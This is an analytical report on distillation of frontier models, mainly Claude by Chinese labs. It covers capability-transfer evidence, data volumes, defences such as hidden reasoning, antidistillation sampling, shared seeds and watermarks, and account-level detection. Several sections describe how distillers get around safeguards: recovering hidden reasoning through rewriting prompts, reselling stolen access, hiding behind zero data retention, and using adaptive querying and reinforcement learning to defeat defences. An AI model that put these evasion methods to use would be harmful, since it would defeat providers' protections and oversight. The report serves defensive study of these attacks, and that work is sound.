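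Training Qwen3-32B on 100,000 examples from GLM-4.7 produced their best model and raised its average score on seven agent tests from 22.8% to 44.8%. The training tasks came from software problems and from questions about Linux and a cryptocurrency, yet the score rose from 6.8% to 47.8% on a medical test and from 9.3% to 44.0% on a financial one. This supports Anthropic's argument that distillation can improve abilities the queries never covered. However, the very low starting scores suggest that Qwen3-32B often failed at the basics of using tools before this training, and much of the gain may have come from fixing that. The training also required no secret access, because GLM-4.7's weights are public.

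Lambert's doubts about strong teachers extend to Claude. In Lambert and Brand's July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, he says he isn't sure that training an Olmo model even on Claude's full reasoning would make the model smarter.

However, all these students are many times smaller than Kimi K3 and the other leading Chinese models. Apple's formula implies that a larger student can imitate a strong teacher more closely. Claude may therefore be a very good teacher for K3 even if it is a poor one for a model with 8 billion weights, though no published experiment has settled this.

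### Dangerous abilities

Anthropic claims that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the exchanges barely touch on them. That goes further than any of these results, and Anthropic published no student model, number of examples or test scores to support it. The same is true of its claim that distillation brings large gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

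The closest published evidence is *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), a study with Anthropic co-authors. In the study, fine-tuning an open model on a protected model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted one on dangerous chemistry tasks. This makes Anthropic's statement more believable, but the study did not cover biology or hacking.

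A student model that gets better at science or programming in general will probably also get better at their dangerous uses, whichever model produced its training data. To show that distillation from Claude adds to the danger, Anthropic would have to compare its student with one trained on answers from a freely available model.

### How much text 151 million exchanges contain

Exchange counts are easier to judge as amounts of text. For the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On the same assumption, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba for May to July come to

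$$151 \text{ million} \times 10{,}000 = 1.51 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

at the low end and about 3.8 trillion at the high end. Alibaba would have collected 75 to 189 times the 20 billion tokens of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

That may be a large overestimate, because it is unclear what Anthropic counts as an exchange. An agent usually works in many small steps and resends the whole history to the model at each one. If every step counts as an exchange, multiplying by the full length counts the same text many times. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection at Nvidia of more than a million agent sessions, with about 39 billion tokens and 30 million tool calls, or roughly 1,300 tokens per call.

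| Tokens per exchange | Total for 151 million exchanges | Multiple of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 (one step of an agent's work) | About 0.2 trillion | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 trillion | 75 |
| 25,000 | 3.8 trillion | 189 |

Much of the text isn't new training material. Interconnects says that most distillation uses a model to refine existing data, as Zhipu did in June, and that this takes many tokens to produce a few good ones. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the 151 million include that work.

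Each addition of text also tends to help less. Raoof and colleagues found no clear gain when they expanded their data from 31,600 examples to 100,000 by collecting more attempts at the same tasks. When they reworded some of the tasks to add variety, the same increase added 7.7 points on a software test and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench. At Nvidia, tripling the fine-tuning data from 33 to 100 billion tokens raised one model's score on a software test from 57.1% to 59.7%, which the researchers consider close to the limit. They also warn that very long fine-tuning can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning.

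Still, Alibaba needed only a small part of this text. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, 1.3% of it would equal Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set, and *s1* used just 1,000 examples. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that new methods appear to have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. A 99% cut would still have left Alibaba with 15 to 38 billion tokens on the Interconnects assumption. The amount of text is therefore unlikely to limit a large distiller. The variety of its questions, the quality of the answers and its skill in using them probably matter more.

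### The gap between American and Chinese models

If distillation transfers a lot of capability, Chinese models should stay closer to American ones than they otherwise would. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. SCSP used Epoch's chart to estimate the gap between the best American and Chinese models, and separately gave scores for two models from 2026.

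| Date | American lead in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 |
| January 2025 | About 3 |
| November 2025 | About 9 |
| Mid-2026 (Claude Fable 5 at 163, Kimi K3 at 158) | 5 |

The last row compares only two models, so the lead of the best American model at the time may have been larger. The gap shrank most before January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then widened during 2025. Anthropic's published counts all come from 2026, so they can't explain the earlier change. OpenAI was concerned about distillation by early 2025, but nobody has published comparable counts for that period.

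Any of several other factors could also narrow the gap without distillation. In the July podcast, Lambert and Brand say that Chinese developers have probably gained much more computing power, partly through chips in other countries, and seem to be buying more training data. They also have fewer customers to serve, which leaves more chips for training. Lambert relays a Moonshot engineer's suggestion that catching up costs less than advancing the frontier. Interconnects adds that Chinese companies approach benchmarks differently, which makes their models look somewhat closer than they are.

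A steady gap also wouldn't show that distillation has no effect, because the gap might have grown without it. SCSP accepts that test scores alone can't separate copied abilities from a company's own progress.

Even with full access to a company's training records, it would be hard to tell how much of a model's capability came from another model's outputs. Raoof and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-weight model in four ways and averaged each version's scores on three tests.

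| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without a teacher's examples | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| With a teacher's examples | 15.1% | 21.7% |

The teacher's examples add 12.4 points without reinforcement learning and 18.1 points with it. Reinforcement learning adds 6.6 points after the examples but only 0.9 on its own, because the untrained model succeeds too rarely to learn from its attempts. Part of the final score therefore depends on both, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them. R1-Zero improved greatly without such examples, but it was a far larger model and worked on mathematics. The teacher's contribution to a Chinese company's coding agent could be anywhere between these cases.

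### The same student with and without the teacher

A controlled test could measure how much a particular teacher model, such as Claude, adds. A developer would give two copies of the same base model the same tasks. One copy would train on Claude's answers, and the other on the same amount of text from the developer's own model or an open one, because a company that loses access to Claude will use the next best source. Both would then go through the same reinforcement learning, and the difference between their final scores would be Claude's contribution.

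Nvidia has come closest. Singhal and colleagues trained a 30-billion-weight model on an extra 100 billion tokens, mostly real code and records of code changes. They did this once with recorded agent sessions making up about a tenth of the text, and once without them. They then fine-tuned both versions, and a third that had skipped the extra training, in the same way.

| Extra training stage | SWE-bench Verified (software) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
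|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without agent sessions | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| With agent sessions | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

The sessions added 3.0, 2.5 and 6.6 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers say that differences of one or two points may be chance, especially on Terminal-Bench. The benefit was much greater when the model worked in unfamiliar conditions. The sessions raised the average score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.9% to 59.8% across six harnesses, the programs that connect a model to files and tools. A test that uses only one harness could miss most of what the student learned.

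But models wrote most of the final fine-tuning data, so all three versions learned from a teacher. The experiment measures how much additional teacher output helps a student that already gets plenty, and it stops before any large-scale reinforcement learning. That may be a fairly realistic comparison for a company like Alibaba, which has strong models of its own.

In the podcast, Brand says it is an open question how much a better teacher helps when the other stages are held fixed. He doubts that a paper will ever answer it, because the company publishing it would have to reveal how it got the hidden reasoning. Anthropic doesn't have that problem, because it can produce Claude's reasoning itself. It has also seen what distillers ask for, and it says it has already run distillation experiments. It could train a large open model on the kind of answers distillers collected, train a second copy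 on answers from an open teacher, and publish both sets of scores. The results would also help replace the invented distillation times in the lead-time model with measured ones.

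## Whether hidden reasoning and altered outputs prevent distillation

Outsiders can't run that test on Claude because Anthropic doesn't share Claude's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning lets a provider sell access to a model while giving distillers less to train on. A provider can also change the wording of the answers, or the random choices behind them, so that a student model learns less.

Distillation is hard to prevent because an answer good enough to use is usually good enough to learn from. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical proof. A researcher who asks for a proof and a distiller both need every step, so leaving steps out harms both. A good defence has to remove something that distillers need much more than customers do.

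### Hidden reasoning

The reasoning trace is the best candidate for hiding, since a student model can learn so much from it and many customers need only the answer. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, and Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. Claude's interface also returns a reference that lets Anthropic's servers find the full, encrypted reasoning when the conversation continues.

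Several Chinese companies still recovered Claude's reasoning by getting the model to write it out again in forms that these protections didn't cover. Anthropic responded with "preserved thinking", introduced with Fable 5.1, which stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. This may also inconvenience honest developers, such as those who shorten old messages to save money. In October, Anthropic estimated that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how much their models learned.

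A summary of a model's reasoning may be enough for distillation, even if the full reasoning stays secret. Javaheri and colleagues trained small models on material derived from the summaries and final answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. They also tested an open teacher whose full reasoning they could see. After reinforcement learning, students trained on its summaries improved about as much as students trained on its full traces. The researchers told all three companies, which agreed to publication.

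Reinforcement learning can make up for poor examples because the student only has to succeed sometimes. If it solves a problem on a share $p$ of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a student trained on full traces would solve a type of problem 20% of the time, and one trained on summaries only 5%. In a test straight after distillation, summarizing would appear to have removed three quarters of the ability. But given 16 attempts at a problem, the weaker student has a 56% chance of solving it at least once, compared with 97% for the stronger one. The weaker student would therefore have at least one success to learn from on more than half of the problems.

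The students that went through both stages had at most 3 billion weights and worked on maths problems with checkable answers. Hidden reasoning may protect more in areas such as writing, where a program can't check which attempts to reward.

### Nine simple defences

A provider could withhold the summary as well, or interfere with the answer itself. Jiang tested nine ways of doing this. Some reworded the teacher's answers, some replaced a share of them with plausible wrong ones, and others removed the working or cut the answer short. Jiang measured the effect on the student, $E$, and the cost to honest users, $C$:

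$$E = \frac{\text{student's score with the defence}}{\text{student's score without it}}, \qquad C = 1 - \frac{\text{teacher's score with the defence}}{\text{teacher's score without it}}$$

A provider wants both numbers to be low. The table gives the student's actual scores, and the last column averages $C$ over the three tests.

| Defence | Student's maths | Student's programming | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Cost to users |
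|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light rewording | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Moderate rewording | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
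| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Removing the working was the only change that had a large effect, and only in maths, where $E$ fell to 0.46. The student ended up worse at maths than it had been before seeing the teacher's answers. Removing the working didn't hurt its programming, probably because a finished program already contains the method. This is a problem for providers, since coding is one of the distillers' main targets.

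Removing the working also cut the teacher's maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%. A commercial model that hides its reasoning may avoid this drop, because its customers still get an answer based on the full reasoning. Jiang had switched off the teacher's separate thinking mode, so all its working was in the visible reply. The size of the drop is odd, because deleting the working from a finished reply shouldn't make a right answer wrong. The deletion may have damaged some answers. If so, the student did badly partly because it trained on damaged answers.

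Jiang used one teacher and one student from the same model family. Defences that rely on wrong answers would probably do even worse in practice, because a careful distiller would discard many of those answers.

### Steering the choice of words

Antidistillation sampling is more selective. When the teacher is about to write a word, the provider estimates how much each possible word would harm a student that trained on it, and makes the harmful ones more likely. Since it doesn't know what model the distiller is training, it uses a small stand-in, called a proxy student. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, write the estimate as

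$$\Delta(y) = \frac{\log p(y;\, \theta_+) - \log p(y;\, \theta_-)}{2\varepsilon}$$

The provider makes two copies of the proxy student. It moves the weights of one copy, $\theta_+$, a small step $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the proxy worse at a chosen task, and moves those of the other, $\theta_-$, the opposite way. If the worsened copy gives word $y$ a higher probability than the improved copy does, then learning to write $y$ probably goes with being worse at the task, and $\Delta(y)$ is positive. The provider then changes the teacher's probability $p_T(y)$ to

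$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{p_T(y)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(y)}}{\sum_j p_T(j)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(j)}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Take the teacher from the weather example, which gave "grey" 60%, "cloudy" 35% and "loud" 5%. If the harm estimates are −0.5, 0 and 2, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the new probabilities are about 49%, 37% and 14%. The student sees "loud" almost three times as often, but so does everybody else.

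Ullah and Khojasteh suggest a minimum standard for such defences: the student should lose more than one percentage point of accuracy for each point the teacher loses. Otherwise the provider might as well sell a worse model. Antidistillation sampling meets this standard in the setting it was designed for, where it lowers the student's accuracy by about 40% when the teacher's falls by 20%. When Ullah and Khojasteh applied it to a model that classifies images, the student lost 5.9 points and the teacher lost 12.2. Their improved version never changes the teacher's top choice, so the teacher loses no accuracy, and the student lost 17.4 points on the same test. But this version works by distorting the probabilities returned with each label, so a distiller can avoid the damage by using only the labels, and the method is of little use to a provider that returns only text.

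Defensive output generation, or DOGe, changes the teacher permanently. The provider retrains its last layer so that its probabilities, $p$, move away from a proxy student's, $q$. The part of the training loss that does this is

$$L_{\text{DOGe}} = -\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Without the minus sign, the sum is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, so minimizing the loss increases that difference and makes the teacher harder to imitate. The formula does not keep the answers correct, so the term needs a small weight when added to the ordinary training objective. One later test used a weight of 0.00003.

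With trace rewriting, the teacher answers normally and a model then rewrites the whole reply before the customer sees it. A student trained on the rewritten reply uses the same loss function as in ordinary distillation from text, so the defence depends entirely on finding a rewrite that is useful to the customer but poor training data for the student. Among newer proposals, *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) presents the reasoning in a more complicated way, and *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) gives it a misleading style. Both acknowledge that these changes can make the text read less naturally.

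Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, deal with interfaces that return the model's scores for every possible word. They want to remove what the scores reveal beyond the correct next word, such as the fact that "cloudy" would have been sensible too. In information theory this is the conditional mutual information $I(X;Z \mid Y)$, or how much the scores $Z$ tell you about the input $X$ once you know the correct word $Y$. It is too hard to calculate for a language model, so Fang and colleagues train a matrix that alters the scores by minimizing

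$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p'(y_n) + \lambda\, \frac{g \cdot g'}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert g' \rVert}$$

Here $p'(y_n)$ is the probability of the correct $n$-th token after the alteration, so the first term keeps the teacher accurate. The original scores would push a proxy student's weights in direction $g$, and the altered scores push them in direction $g'$. The fraction is 1 if the two directions are the same and negative if they are more than 90° apart. In one run it fell from 1 to about −0.2, so the altered scores pushed the student slightly against the original direction.

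The teacher's result on a maths test fell from 53.8% to 50.4%, and a 3-billion-weight student's fell from 50.8% to 44.0%, so the student lost twice as many points. But the same student got 49.4% when it trained on correct worked solutions without the teacher's scores, so a distiller who noticed the problem could ignore the scores. Fang and colleagues tested only students that used the scores, and many providers have already stopped returning them.

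### Distillers who adapt

The encouraging results for antidistillation sampling assumed a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it receives. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies how many queries the distiller can make, how many different questions it has, and what the interface allows. They repeated the original experiment with 5,231 school maths problems and changed these assumptions one at a time.

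Cleaning up the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. This needed no extra queries, and the provider can't prevent it because it happens on the distiller's computers. When the distiller could also make twice as many queries as it had questions, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the three mildest settings of the defence. Using an option that lets customers write the beginning of the model's reply added about 5 more points. Anthropic has removed this option from its models since Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but some other providers still offer it.

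Stronger settings don't necessarily help, because they also give honest users a reason to repeat queries. If a defended model is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer who needs a correct answer will ask about 1.4 times on average. A provider can hardly forbid such repetition, and a distiller who repeats queries at the same rate gets almost all the benefit of undefended answers.

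Libon and colleagues conclude that a defence like this can be worse than none if the provider relies on it and stops looking for a better one. That seems too harsh for a provider that also limits suspicious accounts, because a distiller that has to send more queries still pays more and is more likely to be discovered. But the defence would then depend on how well the provider controls access.

Reinforcement learning also undoes the defence. Javaheri and colleagues tested settings that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. Immediately after distillation, the students did worse than one trained on ordinary answers. After reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared at the 10% and 30% settings, and those students did better than one that had never learned from the teacher. The damage lasted only at the 86% setting, where the teacher's answers were too poor to sell. Javaheri and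 colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the broadest comparison. It tested three of the defences against three ways of distilling. The teacher was a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, the student had 7 billion, and each distiller made 1,000 queries. The table gives the student's average accuracy on six tests.

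| How the student learned | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From replies to a fixed set of questions | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| From replies to questions that build on earlier replies | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| By learning to prefer the teacher's replies to its own | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest drop was 3.5 points, most of the others were about one point or less, and two students did slightly better with a defence than without. With only 1,000 replies to learn from, these students may have gained little from the teacher, which would leave the defences little to take away. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how the defences affected users, so it isn't clear whether even the 3.5-point drop meets the one-for-one standard. Still, three defences designed to spoil training data should have done better against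 distillers who didn't try to get round them.

### Shared randomness across accounts

Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling, a method from Diao and colleagues, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and exploits distillers' need for many accounts. A model chooses its words using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. Providers can choose the seed without making any answer more or less likely overall.

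The provider sorts queries into groups by meaning and counts how many queries each account has sent in each group. It then sets the seed to

$$s = \text{SG}(i, a_i)$$

where $i$ is the group, $a_i$ is the account's count for that group, and SG is a secret function that never gives two different pairs the same seed. A customer with one account gets a new seed every time, so the answers are as good and as varied as before. But if 100 accounts each send their third query about the same geometry problem, they all get the same seed and probably very similar answers. The distiller pays for 100 answers and learns little more than it would from one.

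Suppose a distiller has $K$ accounts that send $T$ queries each. With ordinary sampling, the error from limited data shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. Diao and colleagues show that under their method, if all the queries fall into $N$ groups, this error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{NT}$. For 100 accounts, 20 queries each and 4 groups, their method makes the error five times as large, ignoring constants and some smaller terms.

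They tested the method with a very large Qwen teacher and allowed for mistakes in the grouping.

| Test | Student | Before distillation | Ordinary sampling | Shared seeds | Share of the gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH (competition maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
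| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

This is a much better trade-off than the other defences offer, because ordinary customers lose nothing. The honest users it affects most are those who send similar questions from many accounts, such as academics running large evaluations. Diao and colleagues suggest giving these users separate access without the shared seeds.

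But the students still kept more than half of their gains, and the test favoured the defence. The distiller asked ten versions of each question, and in the maths tests each original question had roughly one group of queries with shared seeds. The shared seeds therefore mainly made the answers to the ten versions more alike. A distiller with ten times as many different questions would probably lose much less. Diao and colleagues accept that the protection weakens when a distiller tries to copy a wide range of abilities. They also accept that a distiller might rearrange its queries to avoid the shared seeds, but they didn't test this.

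### Watermarks

A watermark is meant to help the provider prove afterwards that a student learned from its model, but it doesn't stop the student from learning. In one common design, a secret key and the last few words select a quarter of the vocabulary, and the provider makes those words slightly more likely. A reader won't notice, but someone with the key can count them. In 1,000 words of ordinary text, about 250 should come from the selected quarters. If 1,000 words from a suspect model include 300, that is more than three standard deviations too many, which suggests that the model learned the preference from marked text.

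Diao and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers detected the mark in a student model even when only a small part of its training text carried it. Liu and colleagues had much less success with the same method. They report p-values, which are the chance of getting a result at least as strong from a model that never saw marked text. Investigators often treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that the model did see it.

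| How the student learned | Trained on unmarked answers | Trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| From replies to a fixed set of questions | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| From replies to questions that build on earlier replies | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| By learning to prefer the teacher's replies to its own | 0.028 | 0.177 |

By that standard, the test would have missed two of the three students trained on marked text and wrongly flagged two of the three that weren't. The second row is especially worrying because the evidence looks overwhelming, even though that student had seen no marked text. A campaign with millions of exchanges might leave a clearer mark than these 1,000 replies did, but more data wouldn't necessarily fix the false alarms. Two other watermarks did no better overall. Rewriting the marked answers before training weakened the mark in this test, but also lowered the student's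 accuracy by 2 to 9 points.

Liu and colleagues also tried a method that leaves the answers unmarked and checks whether a suspect model answers a set of test questions the same way the teacher does. The three distilled students matched the teacher on only 25% to 47% of the questions, while an unrelated control, the standard Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, matched it on 70.5%.

Even a reliable watermark would not settle the legal question, because it could show that a model had been trained on Claude's text but not whether its developer had used false accounts, bought saved conversations or collected web pages where other people had posted Claude's answers. DeepSeek said its base model had been trained on text from OpenAI's models because it had accidentally collected web pages containing that text.

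### Altered answers for suspected distillers

A provider could spare most customers by altering answers only for accounts it suspects of distillation. This makes sense if the alteration hurts distillers much more than honest customers suspected by mistake. Jiang's figures suggest that wrong answers would hurt the honest customers more. Replacing 30% of the answers cut the teacher's maths score by 23.5%, which is the loss a wrongly suspected customer would face, but cut the student's score by less than 2%.

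The customer might not find out either. A company whose account is banned knows that something is wrong and can appeal or go elsewhere, but one that secretly receives false answers may build them into its software or act on them. The harm can reach people who have never dealt with the provider. Deliberate errors sent to Moonshot's accounts, for example, would also have misled the Kimi customers whose requests Moonshot relayed.

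Some alterations are less dangerous. Libon and colleagues describe a leak of source code from Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which showed that Anthropic had been adding descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions. These descriptions could spoil a distiller's records without making an answer wrong, although they could still confuse the model if it tried to use one of the tools.

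Openly restricting a suspected account is safer than deceiving it, because an honest customer can see the restriction and ask the provider to lift it. The provider can hide all of the model's reasoning, limit the account's use, or ask for proof of identity, as Anthropic now does when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve.

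## Whether distillers can be detected and refused access

Requiring proof of identity helps only if the provider suspects the right accounts. Since a single request rarely reveals a distiller, providers look for patterns across many requests and accounts.

### What gives a campaign away

A distiller wants a large amount of text about a few valuable skills, and its traffic reflects this. Anthropic's February post lists three signs of distillation: very high volume in a few subjects, highly repetitive prompt structures, and content that closely matches what is most useful for training a model.

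A provider can also discover that several accounts have a common owner. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, so somebody seemed to be spreading one workload across them. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the connection harder to see, but its request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against that company's public product plans.

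The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend some checks that don't require reading prompts. A provider can compare an account's usage with its type of subscription, watch for new accounts that immediately run at their limit, and look for traffic on the scale of a large company. But eSecurity Planet notes that large business workloads can produce some of the same signals. An insurer that wants a model to sort ten million old claims might open an account, run it at the limit from the first day and use the same prompt every time.

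### What hides it

Resellers make all these signs harder to interpret. The network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described in February mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. If only a tenth of an account's requests come from a distiller, its traffic as a whole looks varied. Shared payment details lead to the reseller, who may have many customers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

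Replayed customer conversations lack the repetitive structure, but timing can still be a clue. Most of Xiaomi's requests to Claude arrived just as the free trial of its own model was ending.

Some business customers use Claude under zero data retention, an arrangement in which nobody stores their text after the model replies. This protects confidential information, but it also prevents the provider from searching old conversations for patterns. One platform used it to hide what it was sending to Claude on behalf of dozens of life scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. That case involved biological misuse rather than distillation, but a distiller could hide in the same way.

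Conversations bought from a data vendor are the hardest to detect, and the provider can do little except make the saved text less useful. Anthropic lets only the organization that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 use the reasoning behind the reply, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone who buys the conversation therefore shouldn't be able to recover the full reasoning, but can still train on the visible answer.

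### Why most flagged accounts could be innocent

Suppose a detector catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That sounds accurate, but if distillers are rare, most of the accounts it flags will belong to honest customers. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{c\,d}{c\,d + f\,(1-d)}$$

where $d$ is the share of accounts that belong to distillers, $c$ is the share of distillers that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags. The same formula works for exchanges.

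At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The example below rounds these figures to 3 million and 3,500. The provider's totals of 10 million accounts and 100 million exchanges a day are invented, as are the detector's error rates.

| What the detector checks | Total | From distillers | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
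|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000,000 | 3,500 | 3,325 | 99,965 | 3% |
| Daily exchanges | 100,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,850,000 | 970,000 | 75% |

A provider that banned every flagged account would ban about 100,000 honest customers along with 3,325 distillers' accounts. Flags on exchanges are far more reliable because each distiller's account in this example sends about 857 exchanges a day, compared with about 10 for an ordinary account. But some honest businesses send just as many, and a detector that relied on volume would flag them too.

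A lower rate of false alarms makes flags much more reliable. 许 reports that Anthropic's newest classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of what it checks. At 0.1%, with everything else unchanged, 25% of flagged accounts would belong to distillers, and 97% of flagged exchanges would be theirs. The classifier is probably this accurate because it looks for attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, which honest customers seldom make. A distiller who collects only ordinary answers might not trigger it.

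When a provider flags a customer by mistake, a ban can do more harm than blocking one request, because it may stop a business from working. For interfaces that return a model's scores, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Caliber* that the provider keep a flagged account open but add random noise to the scores it receives. They argue that the provider can then flag accounts more readily, since a mistake harms the customer less.

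With the numbers above, though, at least 30 honest customers would get noisy results for every distiller's account that got them, and flagging accounts more readily would probably make the ratio worse.

### Linking accounts to an organization

Providers can make fewer mistakes by judging accounts in groups. Suppose the provider in the example can sort its accounts into groups of 20 that share payment details, network addresses or timing, and acts only when the detector flags at least 5 accounts in a group. If false alarms are independent, an innocent group has about a 1.4 in a million chance of reaching 5 flags. The provider would expect to act against less than one innocent group out of 500,000, and would catch practically all of the distillers' 175 groups.

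The improvement would be smaller in practice because false alarms in the same group usually have the same cause. If the insurer uses 20 accounts to sort its claims, the detector will probably flag all 20. Somebody has to find out who controls the accounts and what they are using them for.

Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to a particular organization instead of banning them one at a time. Anthropic says this lets it act against the whole operation. That makes sense, because a single ban warns the operator and leaves the other accounts running. The US agencies report that Chinese companies have systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

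The drawback of investigating before banning is the delay. During a ten-day investigation at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, nearly 30 million exchanges would have gone through. A provider can reduce that number by blocking the most suspicious requests immediately and postponing bans until it knows who the customer is.

Tracing the accounts may also lead only to a reseller. Anthropic can ban the reseller for breaking its rules, but the distiller may already have an account with another reseller, and the banned reseller's other customers will lose access too.

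### Region, identity and new accounts

Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. This keeps out companies that obey the rule, and anyone who evades it has to hide, which costs money and leaves evidence. But a location is easy to fake. Most of the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's ten-day operation appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

Identity checks are harder to pass, but they put off honest customers, so Anthropic doesn't demand them from everyone. In February it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the three routes it said distillers exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. It bans suspicious accounts that don't provide proof of identity when asked.

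A company with genuine registration documents can pass such a check. Those of MiniMax's shell company, for example, might not have revealed the owner.

Stolen access is a bigger problem, because the provider has already verified the rightful customer. Resellers often use login details that belong to legitimate companies. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports that attackers hijack corporate AI access and resell it, and that some victims have received bills of over $100,000 for a single day. A sudden rise like that should be easy for the provider or the customer to notice, but a careful thief can avoid one by using less. In one hacking case from Anthropic's September report, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks.

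Limits on new accounts affect distillers more than most customers because distillers have to keep replacing the accounts they lose. If new accounts were limited to 100 exchanges a day, a distiller who relied on them would need 30,000 to reach 3 million exchanges a day, rather than the 3,500 in the example. A startup whose product suddenly became popular would also hit the limit, so the provider would need a quick way to raise it for customers who can show what they are doing.

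Anthropic has introduced narrower restrictions of this kind. Preserved thinking, its protection against edited conversations, applies to API accounts opened after 31 August 2026. Accounts that keep trying to extract the reasoning reportedly face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so distillers pay for blocked attempts, as do the few honest customers whose requests are blocked by mistake.

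Companies can also share what they find. Distillers spread their requests over several AI developers, cloud platforms and resellers, each of which sees only part of the activity. For example, a payment card that Anthropic links to 50 fraudulent accounts might also have paid for OpenAI accounts that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. The US agencies want such sharing to become routine, although antitrust law may limit what competitors can exchange.

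### How quickly banned operators returned

When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool of accounts. Anthropic doesn't say exactly how long this took, but the speed suggests that the other accounts were already set up.

In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts of the platform for life scientists and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its requests. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the platform's users were still reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. The operation was small compared with Alibaba's, so a large company could probably return at least as fast.

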